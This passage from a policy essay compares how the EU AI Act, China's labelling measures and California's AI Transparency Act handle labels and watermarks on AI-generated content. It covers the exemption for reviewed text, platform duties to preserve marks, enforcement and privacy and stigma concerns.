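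The visible label on text is therefore close to a status label. If publishers follow the rule, "AI-generated" on an article about a public matter means a machine wrote it and nobody has properly reviewed it. Readers in Altay and Gilardi's experiments seemed to assume the label meant that AI had written the article entirely, without human supervision. Under the European rule, that assumption is roughly correct.

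The exception should also make the label more informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a website publishes 100 AI-written articles. Editors review 80 of them, and 5 percent of those still contain a serious error. Nobody reviews the other 20, and 20 percent of those contain one. If the site labels all 100 articles, 8 percent of the labelled articles contain a serious error. If it labels only the unreviewed ones, 20 percent do, so the label is a much better reason to check an article before reusing it.

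A review covers only the version the reviewer saw. Under the guidelines, the exception lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text. The guidelines also say that AI-generated summaries of human-written newspaper articles need a label unless someone reviews the summary itself. This rule is sensible because models often drop hedges when they rewrite.

However, the label doesn't tell readers whether anyone has reviewed the item. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) describes the Code's three optional icons as one for deepfakes, one for content generated entirely by AI and one for content that AI has partly altered. An unlabelled article could be human-written, AI-written and reviewed, or AI-written by a publisher that ignored the rule. Publishers that want to avoid a label also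 have a reason to call a quick skim a review. Signatories of the Code promise to maintain policies for human review or editorial control, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), but readers can't tell how carefully anyone followed them.

The exception for text that people have reviewed applies only to visible labels. The duty to add machine-readable marks has no such exception, and a deepfake must be disclosed even if people have reviewed it.

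### What can go unmarked

The guidelines do not require machine-readable marking for source code, short sequences of numbers or letters, or messages between machines that no person will see. According to the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, the Code also exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from its watermarking requirement.

These exemptions make sense for preventing deception, since few people are deceived about who wrote a configuration file, but they leave a serious gap if the aim is to control reuse. People and programs often build on code and figures, and one AI agent can pass an unchecked result to another without any mark. The guidelines do say that an agent should identify itself to its user at key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output, but this does not tell the user that the result is unchecked.

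The duty to add visible labels is narrower still. It doesn't cover a company's internal reports, a consultant's advice to a client, or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. It also doesn't cover people acting in a purely personal capacity, even if they make deepfakes and post them on social media. The AI company must still put a hidden mark in such a deepfake, but the person posting it doesn't have to tell viewers that it is fake, which is a weakness even when judged by the law's own aim.

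### Who is responsible after copying

The Act is weakest at preventing the loss of labels. Under the Act, a social media platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't oblige it to keep the marks. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve them. It also suggests that deployers use contracts to require their distributors to display labels, but those contracts don't bind a stranger who takes a screenshot.

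To make the marks hard to lose, the law requires providers' marking and detection methods to be robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The Code calls for at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is good enough, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). IPTC (2026) reports that signatories also agree to keep existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when their own AI systems transform marked content. Their terms of use must forbid users from deliberately removing the marks.

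The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) considers it unclear whether the platform that carried a deepfake or the provider whose marking failed would be liable if someone removed the marks and spread the deepfake widely. Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as disinformation. Offering users a labelling icon may help a platform meet that duty, but the firm doubts that this would be enough to defend it in a deepfake case.

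In the earlier five-step illustration, preserving every label when output was copied prevented far more reuse than attaching every label did. Article 50 places binding duties on the people who attach labels but only encourages the platforms that could preserve them.

Hidden marks also do little to get a reader's attention. Visible labels must be clear from the moment a person first sees the content, and a notice inside a menu doesn't count. For machine-readable marks, however, the guidelines interpret "first exposure" as the moment when someone opens a detection tool to check an item. Most readers still can't check text for Claude's watermark because they have no access to the detector. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detection tools work together, so that people no longer have to try each company's tool.

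### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, require more of platforms. AI services must embed a label in a file's metadata and add a visible one where the content could confuse the public. Platforms must check for the embedded label and, if they find it, show users a notice. If they find only other signs of AI, they must mark the item as suspected AI content. The measures prohibit maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding these labels, or supplying tools for doing so, but leave the penalties to other laws.

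California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. The Act doesn't cover text. An amendment signed in October 2025 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties and January 1, 2027 for those of large platforms. The platforms will have to show users the origin data they find and avoid knowingly stripping it.

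The table sets the three laws against the five steps from a label to a changed decision.

| Step | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone attaches the label | AI providers and professional users | AI services, and users who post AI content | Large AI providers |
| The label survives copying | Platforms receive encouragement only | Malicious removal is illegal | Large platforms may not knowingly strip marks from 2027 |
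| The user notices it | Visible labels must be clear; hidden marks need a detector | Platforms must add a visible notice | Large platforms must show origin data from 2027 |
| The user understands it | Optional standard icons | The notice identifies AI content | Visible disclosures must be understandable |
| The user acts differently | No duty | No duty | No duty |

As written, China's law is the strongest on the second and third steps because it makes platforms turn a hidden mark into a visible one. Readers in China still learn only that AI made a text, not whether anyone reviewed it. None of the three laws requires people to check labelled output before they cite it or build on it.

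Legislators can go further than labels when they think the harm is serious enough. Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that break this ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3 percent for failing to mark AI output. For large companies, the limit in each case is whichever amount is higher. But the ban targets the systems that make the images, so it isn't a model for handling an AI-written report that may or may not be correct.

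### Enforcement so far

No case about labels under Article 50 seems to have become public by early December 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the Act's first enforcement test to incidents at AI labs.

National authorities are responsible for most enforcement of Article 50, and many were slow to prepare. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for enforcement by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The Commission's AI Office handles some cases, such as chatbots whose maker also built the underlying model. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain, but it is hard to complain about a missing label on content that looks human-made.

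### Objections about privacy

A record of where a file came from can also reveal who made it. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* describes an imagined case from a report by the human rights organisation WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker anonymously sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers. She hasn't used AI, but her editing software follows the C2PA standard and by default attaches her account details to every exported file, so the clip includes her name.

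The European rules don't require labels to identify the creator. The mark only has to show that AI generated or altered the content, and the guidelines say that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. The Code encourages companies to record more of a file's history, but tells them to leave out privacy-sensitive details. The danger is that the same software carries both the AI mark and information about the creator, and that governments might later require names as well.

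WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) proposed requiring companies to record which tools and models processed a file and in what order, while protecting by default any data that could identify people. Under California's law, detection tools must likewise show data about the AI system but not personal data. The final European Code left the fuller record optional, and the guidelines don't require a complete history either. This protects privacy, but nobody has to keep the history that would help trace an error to the work built on it.

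Provenance data can expose people even when it leaves out their names. In another of WITNESS's scenarios, a human rights group hides its staff's identities, but its files carry the signature of an editing tool that few people in the region use. A government matches that signature to videos the group has published under its own name. Checking a file can also expose the reader, because some verification services may log who looked up which item, when and from where. A system that traced every reuse of an unverified item would create many more of these records, so it would be safer inside one organisation than across the open web.

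### Objections about stigma

Writers worry that a watermark will make honest work look fake. CEPA, a policy institute, gives the example of an analyst who isn't a native English speaker. The analyst spends a week researching a subject and checking the evidence, then asks AI to make the prose sound natural. The AI may choose every word of the final version, so a detector could flag the report even though the analyst did the thinking and checking. CREATe, a copyright research centre, reports that some fiction writers fear for their reputations.

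The guidelines answer part of this objection by exempting grammar correction and minor polishing from marking, but not rewrites that change the style or meaning. CREATe also notes that Anthropic says a detected mark is not conclusive. But the United Nations University points out that an employer or teacher who sees a positive result may never read that caution. The university also cites research in which attackers put fake watermarks on human-written text more than 80 percent of the time, for less than $50. Those attacks were on earlier watermarking schemes and may not work on current ones, but they are a good reason not to punish anyone because of a watermark alone.

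The exception for reviewed text is a better answer because it gives writers a reason to have their work checked. The analyst can publish the report without a visible label if it goes through a proper review and someone takes responsibility for it. The hidden watermark remains, however, so an employer with a detector would get the same result for this report as for one that nobody had read.
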